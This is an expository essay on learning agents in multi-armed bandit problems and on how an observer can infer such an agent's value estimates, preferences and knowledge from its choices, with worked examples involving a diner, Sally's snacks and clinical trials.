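# Expected and realised reward: inferring the reasoning of an agent that is still learning

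## A learner, its rewards and an observer

People often have to choose before they know how much each option is worth to them, and they find out by trying. For example, a woman at a restaurant that is new to her orders laksa, a spiced noodle soup, on her first visit and dumplings on the next three. A friend who eats with her sees every order but never hears how she liked the food, and he wonders which dish she prefers. She may dislike laksa, but she may also have had one bad bowl or still be trying different dishes.

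Economists and computer scientists have long studied how to infer preferences from choices. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that most of this work assumes people already act more or less optimally on what they want. The diner does not fit this assumption because she is still finding out what she wants. She is a learner, an agent that chooses repeatedly and revises its estimates based on the rewards it gets. Her friend is the observer, who sees her choices and tries to infer the reasoning behind them.

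### The bandit

The standard mathematical model of the learner's problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. In the model, a gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and can find out which pays best only by playing them.

There are $K$ options, or arms, and $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks an option $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, drawn at random from that option's distribution. The distributions stay the same from round to round. An option's true value, $\mu(a)$, is the mean of its distribution. The learner does not know the true values at the start. In round $t$ she can rely only on her prior beliefs and her history, $(a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$.

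The history contains rewards only for the options the diner chose. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts an investor with a news website. The investor buys one stock in the morning and can look up in the evening how all the others did. The website shows a visitor one headline, so its operator never learns whether she would have clicked on a different one. The diner is in the operator's position, since she learns nothing about the laksa by eating the dumplings.

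Suppose the reward is 1 if she enjoys the meal and 0 if she does not, and the true values are 0.8 for laksa and 0.5 for dumplings. Laksa is the better dish for her, and in the long run she would enjoy four bowls out of five, but her first bowl happened to be a bad one.

### Value estimates

The reward the learner currently expects from an option is her value estimate, $\hat\mu_t(a)$. The simplest version is the average of the rewards the option has given her so far. She does not have to remember them all. When the option's $n$-th reward $r$ arrives, she can update the old average directly:

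$$\hat\mu_{\text{new}} = \hat\mu_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{n}\,(r - \hat\mu_{\text{old}})$$

The bracketed term is the reward minus the reward she expected. Her estimate after the first reward equals that reward, but the tenth reward moves the estimate by only a tenth of the difference, so one bad evening barely changes an estimate based on long experience.

But a running average has no value before the first reward, and if the first bowl of laksa is bad, it puts laksa at exactly 0. Bayes' rule, which revises a belief using new evidence, changes the estimate less abruptly. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of $\mu$. When rewards are 0 or 1, a convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the interval from 0 to 1. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through this case.

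Suppose she begins by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If a dish's true value is $\mu$, she has probability $\mu$ of enjoying it and $1-\mu$ of not enjoying it. Bayes' rule multiplies her belief in each possible $\mu$ by the probability that $\mu$ gives to what actually happened. After $s$ good meals and $f$ bad ones, her belief in $\mu$ is therefore proportional to $\mu^s(1-\mu)^f$. That is the Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$, and its mean serves as her value estimate:

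$$\hat\mu = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

So the whole calculation comes down to counting. An untried dish stands at 1/2, one bad meal takes it to 1/3, and one good meal takes it to 2/3. A dish she does not order keeps its old counts. Her four visits might have gone like this:

| Visit | Order | Enjoyed? | Running averages afterwards (laksa, dumplings) | Beta means afterwards (laksa, dumplings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
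| 1 | laksa | no | 0, none yet | 0.33, 0.50 |
| 2 | dumplings | yes | 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 3 | dumplings | no | 0, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.50 |
| 4 | dumplings | no | 0, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.40 |

### Greedy choice, exploration and regret

A greedy choice is the option with the highest current value estimate. If the diner uses the Beta means as her estimates, all her orders were greedy, because the two dishes tied on the first visit and dumplings had the higher mean on every later visit.

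A learner that always chooses the option with the highest estimate can get stuck on an inferior one. If the diner went by running averages, she would never order laksa again, because its average is 0 and a single good plate of dumplings keeps theirs above 0 for ever. With Beta means, two more bad plates of dumplings would lower their estimate to 2/7, and she would go back to laksa. But Bayesian updating does not always prevent the problem. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy Bayesian learner ten thousand times on three options with true values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and it did not always settle on the best one. For example, two early successes with the worst option raise its estimate to 3/4 while the untried options stay at 1/2. As the learner keeps choosing that option, its estimate drifts towards 0.7, which is still above 1/2, so the learner may never try the others.

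A learner can avoid this problem by exploring, which means choosing an option partly to learn more about it. Another example in the tutorial shows when this is worthwhile. A learner has tried option 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, option 2 a thousand times with 400, and option 3 only five times with two. The greedy choice is option 1. Option 3 has a lower estimate, about 0.43, but after only five tries that estimate is very uncertain, and the probability that option 3 is the best is still about 0.18. A learner with many rounds ahead therefore has good reason to test it. Option 2 is not worth trying again, because a thousand tries have shown that it is almost certainly not the best.

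Learners can explore in several ways. An ε-greedy learner usually makes the greedy choice but, with a small probability ε, picks an option at random, so it tries option 2 as often as option 3. In Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, the learner draws one plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. In the example, it would choose option 3 in about 18 per cent of rounds and option 2 almost never. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods use no randomness. The learner adds a bonus to each estimate, larger for less-tried options, and picks the option with the highest total.

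Exploration costs something, and so does failing to explore. The usual measure of both is regret, the total true value that the learner loses by not choosing the best option every time. Write $\mu^*$ for the highest true value, $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$ for the true gap between the best option and option $a$, and $N_a(T)$ for the number of times the learner has chosen $a$. Then

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t) = \sum_a \Delta(a)\,N_a(T)$$

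The diner's true gap for dumplings is 0.3 and she has ordered them three times, so her regret after four visits is 0.9. The formula uses true values, not realised rewards, which are the rewards her choices brought. It therefore adds 0.3 for the dumplings she enjoyed and nothing for the laksa she did not. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) call the average of this regret pseudo-regret. They distinguish it from a stricter measure that compares the learner with whichever option turned out best on the rewards that actually came up, luck included.

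A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per choice, $R(T)/T$, shrinks towards zero. Despite the name, such a learner may keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. If regret grows like the square root of $T$, for instance, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and about 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per choice falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A diner who always orders the dumplings loses 0.3 on every visit, so their average regret never shrinks and they are not a no-regret learner.

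### What the observer sees and wants to know

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) describes a person playing slot machines in a casino while a companion watches which machines they choose. The companion sees the choices $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ in order, but not the payouts. This setup is usual in the field, and it is realistic when the reward is private, such as the pleasure of a meal or, in an example from Chan and colleagues, of having one's desk arranged in a particular way.

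Observers have different aims, but many want to infer the true values. Chan and colleagues define the inverse bandit problem as recovering the parameters of the reward distributions from the learner's choices alone. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user samples a range of genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. The service wants to identify this preference, but her early viewing is a poor guide to it.

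Petriconi and colleagues instead try to infer the learner's own estimates, reasoning that these drive the behaviour of someone who is still learning. The two targets give opposite answers to the question of which dish the diner likes better. After the fourth visit, her true values are still 0.8 for laksa and 0.5 for dumplings, while her Beta means are 0.33 and 0.40. The true gap is 0.3 in favour of laksa, but the estimated gap, the difference between her own estimates, is 0.07 in favour of dumplings.

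An observer may also want to know the learning rule that turns the learner's history into her next choice. Greedy choice, Thompson sampling and UCB are all candidates, and more than one of them can produce the same run of orders. Some methods take the rule as known and work back from it. Petriconi and colleagues assume only that the observer knows the rule's broad family and can estimate how likely the learner was to pick each option in each round.

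### The fixed-expert assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They also point out its central difficulty, that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If someone always orders dumplings, any values that rank dumplings highest would explain it, and so would values of zero for everything on the menu, since every choice is then equally good.

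Allowing the agent some mistakes eases the difficulty a little, because the frequency of the mistakes carries information. The usual model is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mu(a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta\,\mu(b))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better options. A regular customer who shares the diner's tastes but already knows the menu would order at random if $\beta = 0$. She would order laksa about 82 per cent of the time at $\beta = 5$, and more than 99 per cent at $\beta = 20$. Mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. If the dishes were worth 0.8 and 0.75, a customer with $\beta = 5$ would choose the worse one on 44 per cent of visits.

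Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use the Boltzmann model, and give one justification for it. If we assume only that an agent is content to come within some margin of the best reward on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds the least further information about how it chooses, with a smaller $\beta$ for a wider margin. An observer can then apply Bayes' rule to the agent's choices, giving more weight to values that make those choices likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) both describe the model as still the usual way to represent the people whose comparisons of answers are used to train language models, and the first adds that standard methods hold $\beta$ fixed.

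This use of the formula relies on the fixed-expert assumption, which has two parts. The agent already knows its values, and it follows one unchanging, nearly optimal rule. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, use "stationarity" for the assumption that the rule does not change. Stationarity makes the observer's work much easier, because in a bandit the choices become independent draws from a single distribution, so the observer can ignore their order and just count them. If a regular orders dumplings fifteen times and laksa five times, the ratio of three to one gives the estimate $\beta\,(\mu_{\text{dumplings}} - \mu_{\text{laksa}}) = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. This estimates only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in values, so the observer cannot tell a strong preference with careless choices from a mild preference with careful ones.

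A learner breaks the assumption because she does not know the true values in the formula and acts on estimates that change with each reward. Her choice probabilities therefore change in response to rewards the observer never sees. An observer who treats her as an expert with fixed estimates may mistake her early errors for preferences.

The formula can still describe a learner if her current estimates $\hat\mu_t(a)$ replace the true values $\mu(a)$. Giles and Chan simulate learners this way, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do the same for one of their two kinds of learner, but also require the estimates to approach the true values over time. They need this condition because the Boltzmann formula, with its fixed $\beta$, is not itself a model of learning or exploration. It describes an agent that sometimes fails to pick the option it thinks is best, whereas an exploring agent passes over that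 option in order to learn something.

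## Expected reward, realised reward and hindsight

Whether a learner's choice was a mistake depends on what we compare it with. People use at least four standards, often without saying which:

- **Value estimate.** She chose the option with the highest value estimate at the time. Greedy choices meet this standard by definition.
- **True value.** She chose the option with the highest true value.
- **Realised reward.** Her choice paid at least as much in that round as any other option would have paid.
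- **Long-run plan.** Given what she knew, her choice belonged to the plan with the highest expected total reward over all the rounds to come.

Options A and B have the same true values as the diner's two dishes, so A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. The learner starts with a uniform belief about each option's success rate, and has so far seen one success from A, and two successes and one failure from B. Her beliefs are therefore Beta(2,1) for A, with mean 0.67, and Beta(3,2) for B, with mean 0.60.

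On day 1 she picks A and it fails. Her belief about A becomes Beta(2,2), and its mean falls to 0.50. On day 2 she picks B, which now has the higher mean, and it succeeds. Her belief about B becomes Beta(4,2), and its mean rises to 0.67.

| Standard | Day 1: she chose A | Day 2: she chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | met (0.67 against 0.60) | met (0.60 against 0.50) |
| True value | met (0.8 against 0.5) | not met (0.5 against 0.8) |
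| Realised reward | at best a tie, since A paid 0 | met, since B paid 1 |
| Long-run plan | met | met |

The learner reasoned equally well on both days, but someone who saw only the rewards would call day 1 the mistake, while someone who knew only the true values would say it was day 2. She still ends day 2 with her estimates in the wrong order, because A happened to give less than its true value and B happened to give more.

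### Why nobody can choose by realised reward

A rule of choice has to be based on what the learner knows. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) accordingly define a strategy as a rule that maps past information, and possibly a random draw, to the next option. "Choose whichever option will give a reward today" is not a strategy in this sense, because the learner has not yet seen today's reward.

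The learner does not know the true values either, but she learns something about them from every reward, so her estimates can improve. Experience does not help her predict the luck of a particular day. In the bandit model, each reward is independent of earlier ones once the true values are fixed, so even after a million rounds she cannot tell whether A will fail tomorrow.

Even a learner who knew the true values would sometimes choose the option that turned out worse. She would choose A every day, and if the two options' outcomes are independent, A would fail when B would have succeeded on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of days. She would succeed on 80 per cent of days and a clairvoyant on 90 per cent. Learning cannot close this gap, because she already knows the true values. People with outcome bias, who judge by realised reward, would still find fault with one in ten of her choices.

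### Facts or evidence

The true-value standard depends on the facts, while the value-estimate and long-run standards depend on what the learner knows. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about right action. Objectivism, as Spelman defines it in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, holds that what morality requires of an agent does not depend on her beliefs or evidence.

The best-known case against the view that the facts alone settle what someone ought to do comes from Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She has three drugs, and the first will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, one would cure John and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. On this view, she ought to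 prescribe the cure. Jackson thinks she obviously ought to prescribe the first drug.

Jill's case is harder for the objectivist than the learner's first day. The learner chose A because she thought it was probably the best option, so an objectivist can say that she was trying to do what was objectively right. Jill knows that the safe drug is not the best of the three. She prescribes it because a wrong guess between the other two would kill the patient. If we score a cure at 100, relief at 80 and death at −10,000, choosing between the two risky drugs at random scores −4,950 on average.

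Many utilitarians moved from actual to expected utility because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, which seemed to make the older theory useless as a guide. Feldman, who also uses Jill's case, argues that the move does not solve this problem. The argument has some force, because calculating expected utility requires a full list of treatments and possible outcomes, with a probability and a value for each, and a working doctor seldom has such a list. But Feldman's point only removes one argument for the evidence-based view, and does not give Jill a reason to gamble with John's life.

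Objectivists can also point to how we talk about inquiry. If a quick test would identify the cure, Jill should run it, and we naturally describe her as finding out what she ought to prescribe, as if the answer were already there. Their opponents can reply that the test would change what she ought to do.

Jackson's allies disagree among themselves. Kiesewetter, in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, separates those who think the right act depends on the agent's beliefs, including Jackson, from those who think it depends on her evidence. He also describes a third group, which holds that "ought" has several senses. On that view, Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug relative to her evidence and the cure relative to the facts. This third view is enough for someone judging a learner, who can say that choosing B on day 2 was right on the learner's evidence and wrong on the facts without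 deciding which verdict has more authority.

### Why an error can last

After day 2 the learner thinks B is better. If she is greedy, she gets no new results from A while B is ahead, so only enough failures from B could change her mind. Her counts for B are 4 and 2, so A moves ahead only once B has failed three more times than it has succeeded from then on. B succeeds half the time, so this will happen eventually, but there is about a 24 per cent chance that it will take more than 100 days. If B's true value were 0.6, she would have about a 70 per cent chance of never going back to A, although A would still be better by 0.2.

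A learner who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers her error, but if she underestimates it, she avoids it and the error remains. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then never sits on any stove again, hot or cold. They offer it as an alternative explanation of risk aversion and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character or culture. An option with variable rewards is more likely to turn out badly on the first try, so a learner may avoid it without disliking risk.

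She can underestimate the option even if she doesn't avoid it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that trying it less often after a poor start is enough. In his example, the rewards average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, ten further samples dilute them to an expected final average of 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one further sample dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final average is biased downwards. Its expected value is −0.141, and it is negative in about 59 per cent of cases.

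Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a more general result for rules that are more likely to pick an option again the better its results so far. These rules include greedy choice, ε-greedy and a version of UCB. Under them, the mean reward a learner receives from an option is, on average, below its expected reward, unless the number of times the learner chooses the option does not depend on its results.

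We can check this on A and B. Suppose a learner with no earlier experience tries each option once, then tries the one with the better result again, choosing A if they tie. If A succeeds at first, which has probability 0.8, she always tries it again, and its expected average is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If A fails and B fails too, she tries A again, and its expected average is 0.4. But if A fails and B succeeds, A's average stays at 0. The expected average for A is therefore

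$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.76$$

Trying A a second time in every case would have made its average estimate exactly 0.8. The formulas that Nie and colleagues derive for this set-up give the same shortfall of 0.04 for A and one of 0.025 for B, so the better option can have the larger bias.

The averages are wrong here even though the learner calculates them correctly. A Bayesian learner does better because she allows for the size of each sample. Denrell shows that if true values vary as her prior assumes, her final estimates equal the prior mean on average, because a rational learner who expected new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction would already have moved it. But when rewards and prior are both normally distributed, and a better first impression leads to more samples, more than half of such learners still end up with estimates below the prior mean.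 Those with a poor first impression take few further samples, so their estimates stay near that impression, while those with a good first impression take many, and some of their estimates fall a long way.

If a learner judges options by their average reward so far, the bias shrinks as she keeps sampling, but a greedy learner may stop sampling an option, as the diner would with laksa. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) presents this trap as the classic argument against greedy choice. If the learner starts by trying each option once, she falls into the trap whenever A fails and B succeeds, which happens in one case in ten.

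More initial data makes failure less likely, but only slowly. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies people who arrive one after another, see how earlier choices turned out and pick what looks best, so that together they act like one greedy learner. The simplest way for them to fail is for every early trial of the good option to go badly, which soon becomes very unlikely as trials are added. The paper proves that failure is much more likely than that. When the options are close in value, the paper's lower bound on the probability of failure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of early trials, so four times as much data only halves the bound.

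*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows how a learner can stay stuck on one option, a "decoy", even when rewards are random. The proof combines two events. Misleading early samples make every other option look worse than the decoy, and the decoy's own average then stays close to its true value in every later round. The two events involve different options, so they are independent and there is a positive probability that both occur. If they do, the learner chooses the decoy for ever.

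### Giving up reward now to learn

To avoid this trap the learner must explore, at some cost in expected reward. The Gittins index shows when that cost is worth paying.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. It begins with a search problem called Pandora's box. A searcher has an offer of 10 and can open two closed boxes at a cost of 1 each. One holds either 14 or nothing, with equal probability. The other holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. She may open both but keep only one reward.

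If she could open only one box, she should open the first, for an expected total of 11, compared with 10.6 for the second. But she can open the other box if the one she tries is empty, so she should start with the second, even though it is more likely to be empty. Her expected total is then 11.4, compared with 11.3 if she starts with the first. Looking only one step ahead would therefore lead her to open the boxes in the wrong order.

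A box's index is the certain offer $g$ at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. For the first box this means $\tfrac12(14-g)=1$, so $g=12$. For the long shot it means $\tfrac15(18-g)=1$, so $g=13$. The best plan is to open the box with the highest index, as long as that index is above the best offer in hand.

In a bandit, the certain alternative is a fixed reward in every round. Suppose a reward one round later counts for $d$ times as much, where $d$ is slightly below 1. The index of an option is the fixed reward at which the learner would be indifferent between taking it for ever and trying the option, with the right to give up and take the fixed reward later. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, write it as

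$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1} d^i r_i\right]}{E\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1} d^i\right]}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward from the option's $i$-th further try, counting from zero, and $\tau$ is the number of tries before the learner stops, which may depend on the results she sees. The index is the highest average reward per round that any such stopping rule can achieve, with later rounds counting for less. It is higher than the value estimate because she can stop if the option turns out badly and continue if it turns out well.

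John Gittins and David Jones proved in 1974 that always choosing the option with the highest index maximises the expected total discounted reward. The theorem requires infinitely many rounds and options that change only when the learner chooses them. Choosing by index saves a great deal of computation, because she can calculate each option's index separately.

Villar and colleagues tabulate the index for $d = 0.99$. An untried option, with a uniform belief and a value estimate of 0.50, has an index of 0.87. On day 1 the learner's indices were 0.910 for A and 0.827 for B. On day 2 A's index fell to 0.784, while B's stayed at 0.827. So her greedy choices also followed the best long-run plan on both days (see the table at the start of this section).

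If she chooses B again on day 3, as both rules recommend, and it fails, her belief about B becomes Beta(4,3), with a mean of 0.57 and an index of 0.770. A still has a mean of 0.50 and an index of 0.784. A greedy learner stays with B. A learner who follows the index goes back to A on day 4, giving up 0.07 of expected reward. She does not know that A is truly better, but she has less evidence about it, so another try could teach her more. For normally distributed rewards, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that greater uncertainty in the learner's prior belief never lowers the index.

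How much she should explore also depends on how many rounds she has left. For a fixed number of rounds, Villar and colleagues use a related index that approximates the best plan. With 40 rounds left and no discounting, A's index is still slightly higher than B's, at 0.724 against 0.721. In the last round, she can't use anything new she learns, so the index equals the value estimate and B is the right choice.

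They also compare the rules in 10,000 simulated clinical trials, each with 148 patients and two treatments that work 30 and 50 per cent of the time. On average, the greedy rule gave the better treatment to 78 per cent of patients and the Gittins rule to 86 per cent. The difference in successes was smaller, with an average of 67.8 for the greedy rule and 70.2 for the Gittins rule. Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 74. The greedy rule's results also varied much more from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 12 successes against 7, because it can settle early on either the better or the worse treatment.

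Even the best plan does not guarantee that the learner finds the best option. When later rewards count for less, she eventually expects to lose more reward by testing an unpromising option again than she would gain from the test, so she may settle permanently on the wrong one. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that this holds only with discounting. A learner who wants her average regret to shrink to zero, whatever the true values are, must never completely stop trying any option.

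### How often a good learner must choose the worse option

*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) works out how many such tries she needs. The result applies to rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$, such as $\sqrt{T}$ or $T^{0.01}$, on every problem of a given kind. This condition excludes the rule "always choose A", which makes the best choice in every round when A is best but the worse choice in every round when B is best.

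For any rule that meets the condition, the expected number of times the learner chooses an inferior option $a$ satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{E[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu(a), \mu^*)}$$

where, for rewards of 0 or 1,

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\bigl[\ln p - \ln q\bigr] + (1-p)\,\bigl[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

The quantity kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from an option with success rate $p$ show that its rate is not $q$. For B against A it is

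$$0.5\,\bigl[\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.8\bigr] + 0.5\,\bigl[\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.2\bigr] \approx 0.223$$

Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is therefore about $\ln(10{,}000)/0.223 \approx 41$ choices of B, with a regret of about 12. Over a million rounds it rises only to about 62, because wrong choices become very rare but never stop.

A rough argument explains the logarithm. Suppose B were really slightly better than A, with a success rate just above 0.8. A run of bad luck could still make it look like an option with a rate of 0.5. The probability of such a run over $n$ tries is roughly $e^{-0.223n}$. A learner who gave up on B after that run would choose wrongly in nearly all of the $T$ rounds. To keep the expected loss small, she has to keep testing B until the probability of such a run falls to about $1/T$, which takes $\ln T/0.223$ tries. After 41 tries, the probability is about one in 10,000. She has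 to make these tests even when B is worse, because she cannot tell in advance whether it is.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives upper and lower bounds on kl that are both proportional to the square of the gap between the options' true values, so options that are close in value take far more tries to tell apart. If B's true value were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the 41 choices would become about 1,250.

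Lai and Robbins also used upper confidence bounds, the idea behind the UCB methods, to construct rules that reach the bound. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) shows that an index Tze Leung Lai proposed in 1987 has regret whose leading term matches the bound, with guarantees that hold for a finite number of rounds. The best learners therefore make a logarithmic number of wrong choices, and no rule can avoid them in the long run.

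But the bound is asymptotic, so 41 is not a minimum for any particular run of 10,000 rounds. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on six options with success rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent, and its regret was well below the lower bound unless $T$ was extremely large. They describe three phases. In the first, the learner chooses all the options about equally often and regret grows almost linearly. In the second, she begins to see differences between them. Regret grows logarithmically only in the third, which many real learners never reach.

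They also prove a bound for the early phase that doesn't depend on taking a limit. It applies to any rule that, on average, chooses the best option at least as often as random picking would. For true values of 0.80 and 0.79, it implies that the worse option's expected share of the learner's choices is at least a quarter throughout the first 400 rounds.

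## What a choice and a change of choice reveal

A learner who reasons well still makes many wrong choices early on, so an observer who wants to infer her preferences from her choices must also consider what she knew when she made them. Suppose Sally takes a cookie from a jar and eats it. We would normally conclude that she likes cookies and will take one again. Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, point out that this assumes she already knew she liked them. If she had never tasted one, her choice shows only that she expected to like it.

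Psychologists usually explain such an action by a belief and a desire. Sally believes there are cookies in the jar, and she wants one. Most accounts treat the two as independent and take beliefs to be about the world. But people also have beliefs about their own desires, and these can be vague or mistaken like any other belief. An earlier paper, *Beliefs about desires* (Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues), gives the example of a friend buying food at a market. At home, her purchases show what she likes. In a foreign country where she has never tasted the food, they show only her best guess about what she will like.

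### Expected reward and expected cost

The formal version of this idea starts from the utility of a plan, which is the reward $R(S)$ of reaching a state $S$ minus the cost $C(A)$ of the actions $A$ that lead there. Sally knows neither exactly, so she acts on her expectations of them:

$$E[U(S,A)] = E[R(S)] - E[C(A)]$$

The term $E[R(S)]$ is her value estimate. The cost term matters because an observer learns more from a choice that takes effort than from an easy one. Suppose Sally can reach an apple with 1 unit of effort, while an orange on the top shelf takes 3. If she climbs up for the orange, she must expect to enjoy it at least 2 units more than the apple. If she takes the apple, she may still like oranges slightly better. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) argues that people reason this way about one another from early childhood.

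These inferences are about what Sally expected. If she chose the orange before finding out it was on the top shelf, her choice shows only that she expected to like it more than the apple. Similarly, someone who joins a committee and then rarely attends may have misjudged how much work it would be.

A well-informed agent's estimates are closer to the truth, so she is more likely to pick the best option. Her estimates also shift less with each new experience, so she is less likely to change her choice afterwards. A change of choice is therefore evidence that the agent did not know her own tastes at the start, an inference that even four- and five-year-olds can make.

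An observer can combine these ideas using Bayes' rule. The formal model in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* infers costs and rewards from actions, with Boltzmann-rational choice and, for simplicity, an agent who has perfect information. To allow for a learner, the observer also has to infer her knowledge $K$. If the costs are equal, this gives

$$P(R, K \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid R, K)\,P(R, K)$$

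### The case of Sally

Sally chooses between two snacks, A and B, which are equally easy to get. The observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer A or B and, whichever she prefers, equally likely to be experienced or naive. An experienced Sally picks her favourite 90 per cent of the time. A naive Sally picks it 60 per cent of the time on her first choice, perhaps because its smell gives her a hint, and 90 per cent of the time after one taste.

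There are four possibilities, each with a prior probability of 0.25. When Sally picks A, the observer multiplies each prior by the probability of that choice:

- Prefers A, experienced: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- Prefers A, naive: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.150
- Prefers B, experienced: 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025
- Prefers B, naive: 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.100

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by this total gives 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. The probability that she prefers A is therefore 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. The probability that she is naive is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, unchanged, because both kinds of Sally are equally likely to begin with A when the observer doesn't know her favourite.

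Next time, Sally picks B. She has now had a taste, so the probability of her picking B is 0.1 if she prefers A and 0.9 if she prefers B, whether or not she was naive at first. The observer multiplies again, and the products add up to 0.30.

| Possibility | After A | Chance of B next | Product | After A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, experienced | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Prefers A, naive at first | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
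| Prefers B, experienced | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Prefers B, naive at first | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.60 |

The probability that she prefers B is now 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75, and the probability that she was naive is 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70. One change of choice has reversed the observer's view of her tastes and given him evidence about her knowledge.

An observer who assumes that Sally is experienced compares only two possibilities. If she prefers A, the probability that she chooses A and then B is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If she prefers B, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. He ends up at 50:50 because he gives her first choice as much weight as her second.

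His assumption causes a much smaller error if she picks A twice. He then puts the probability that she prefers A at 0.99, while the observer who allows for naivety puts it at 0.96.

### What the result depends on

The numbers change considerably with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and repeats the calculation for A followed by B.

| Assumption | Prefers B | Was naive |
|---|---|---|
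| Original case | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Naive Sally's first choice is a coin toss | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| After one taste, naive Sally picks her favourite 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Naive Sally learns nothing and stays at 60% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Only one Sally in ten is naive | 0.57 | 0.21 |

The observer can infer Sally's tastes from her switch only if a naive Sally learns from the first snack. If she learned nothing, her second choice would be no better informed than her first, and the two would cancel out as evidence of what she prefers. The observer would still suspect that she was naive, because someone who picks almost at random switches more often than someone who picks her favourite 90 per cent of the time.

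The figure of 90 per cent after one taste is high, because Sally has tasted only A and still has to guess about B. The diner, whose true values were 0.8 and 0.5, is a more realistic learner. If she starts with equal Beta means and chooses greedily, she picks a dish at random on her first visit and changes after a bad meal. She switches away from the better dish with probability 0.2 and from the worse one with probability 0.5, so her second choice is the better dish only 65 per cent of the time. If naive Sally behaved like this, the observer would put the probability that she prefers B at 0.64 and the probability that she was naive at 0.66.

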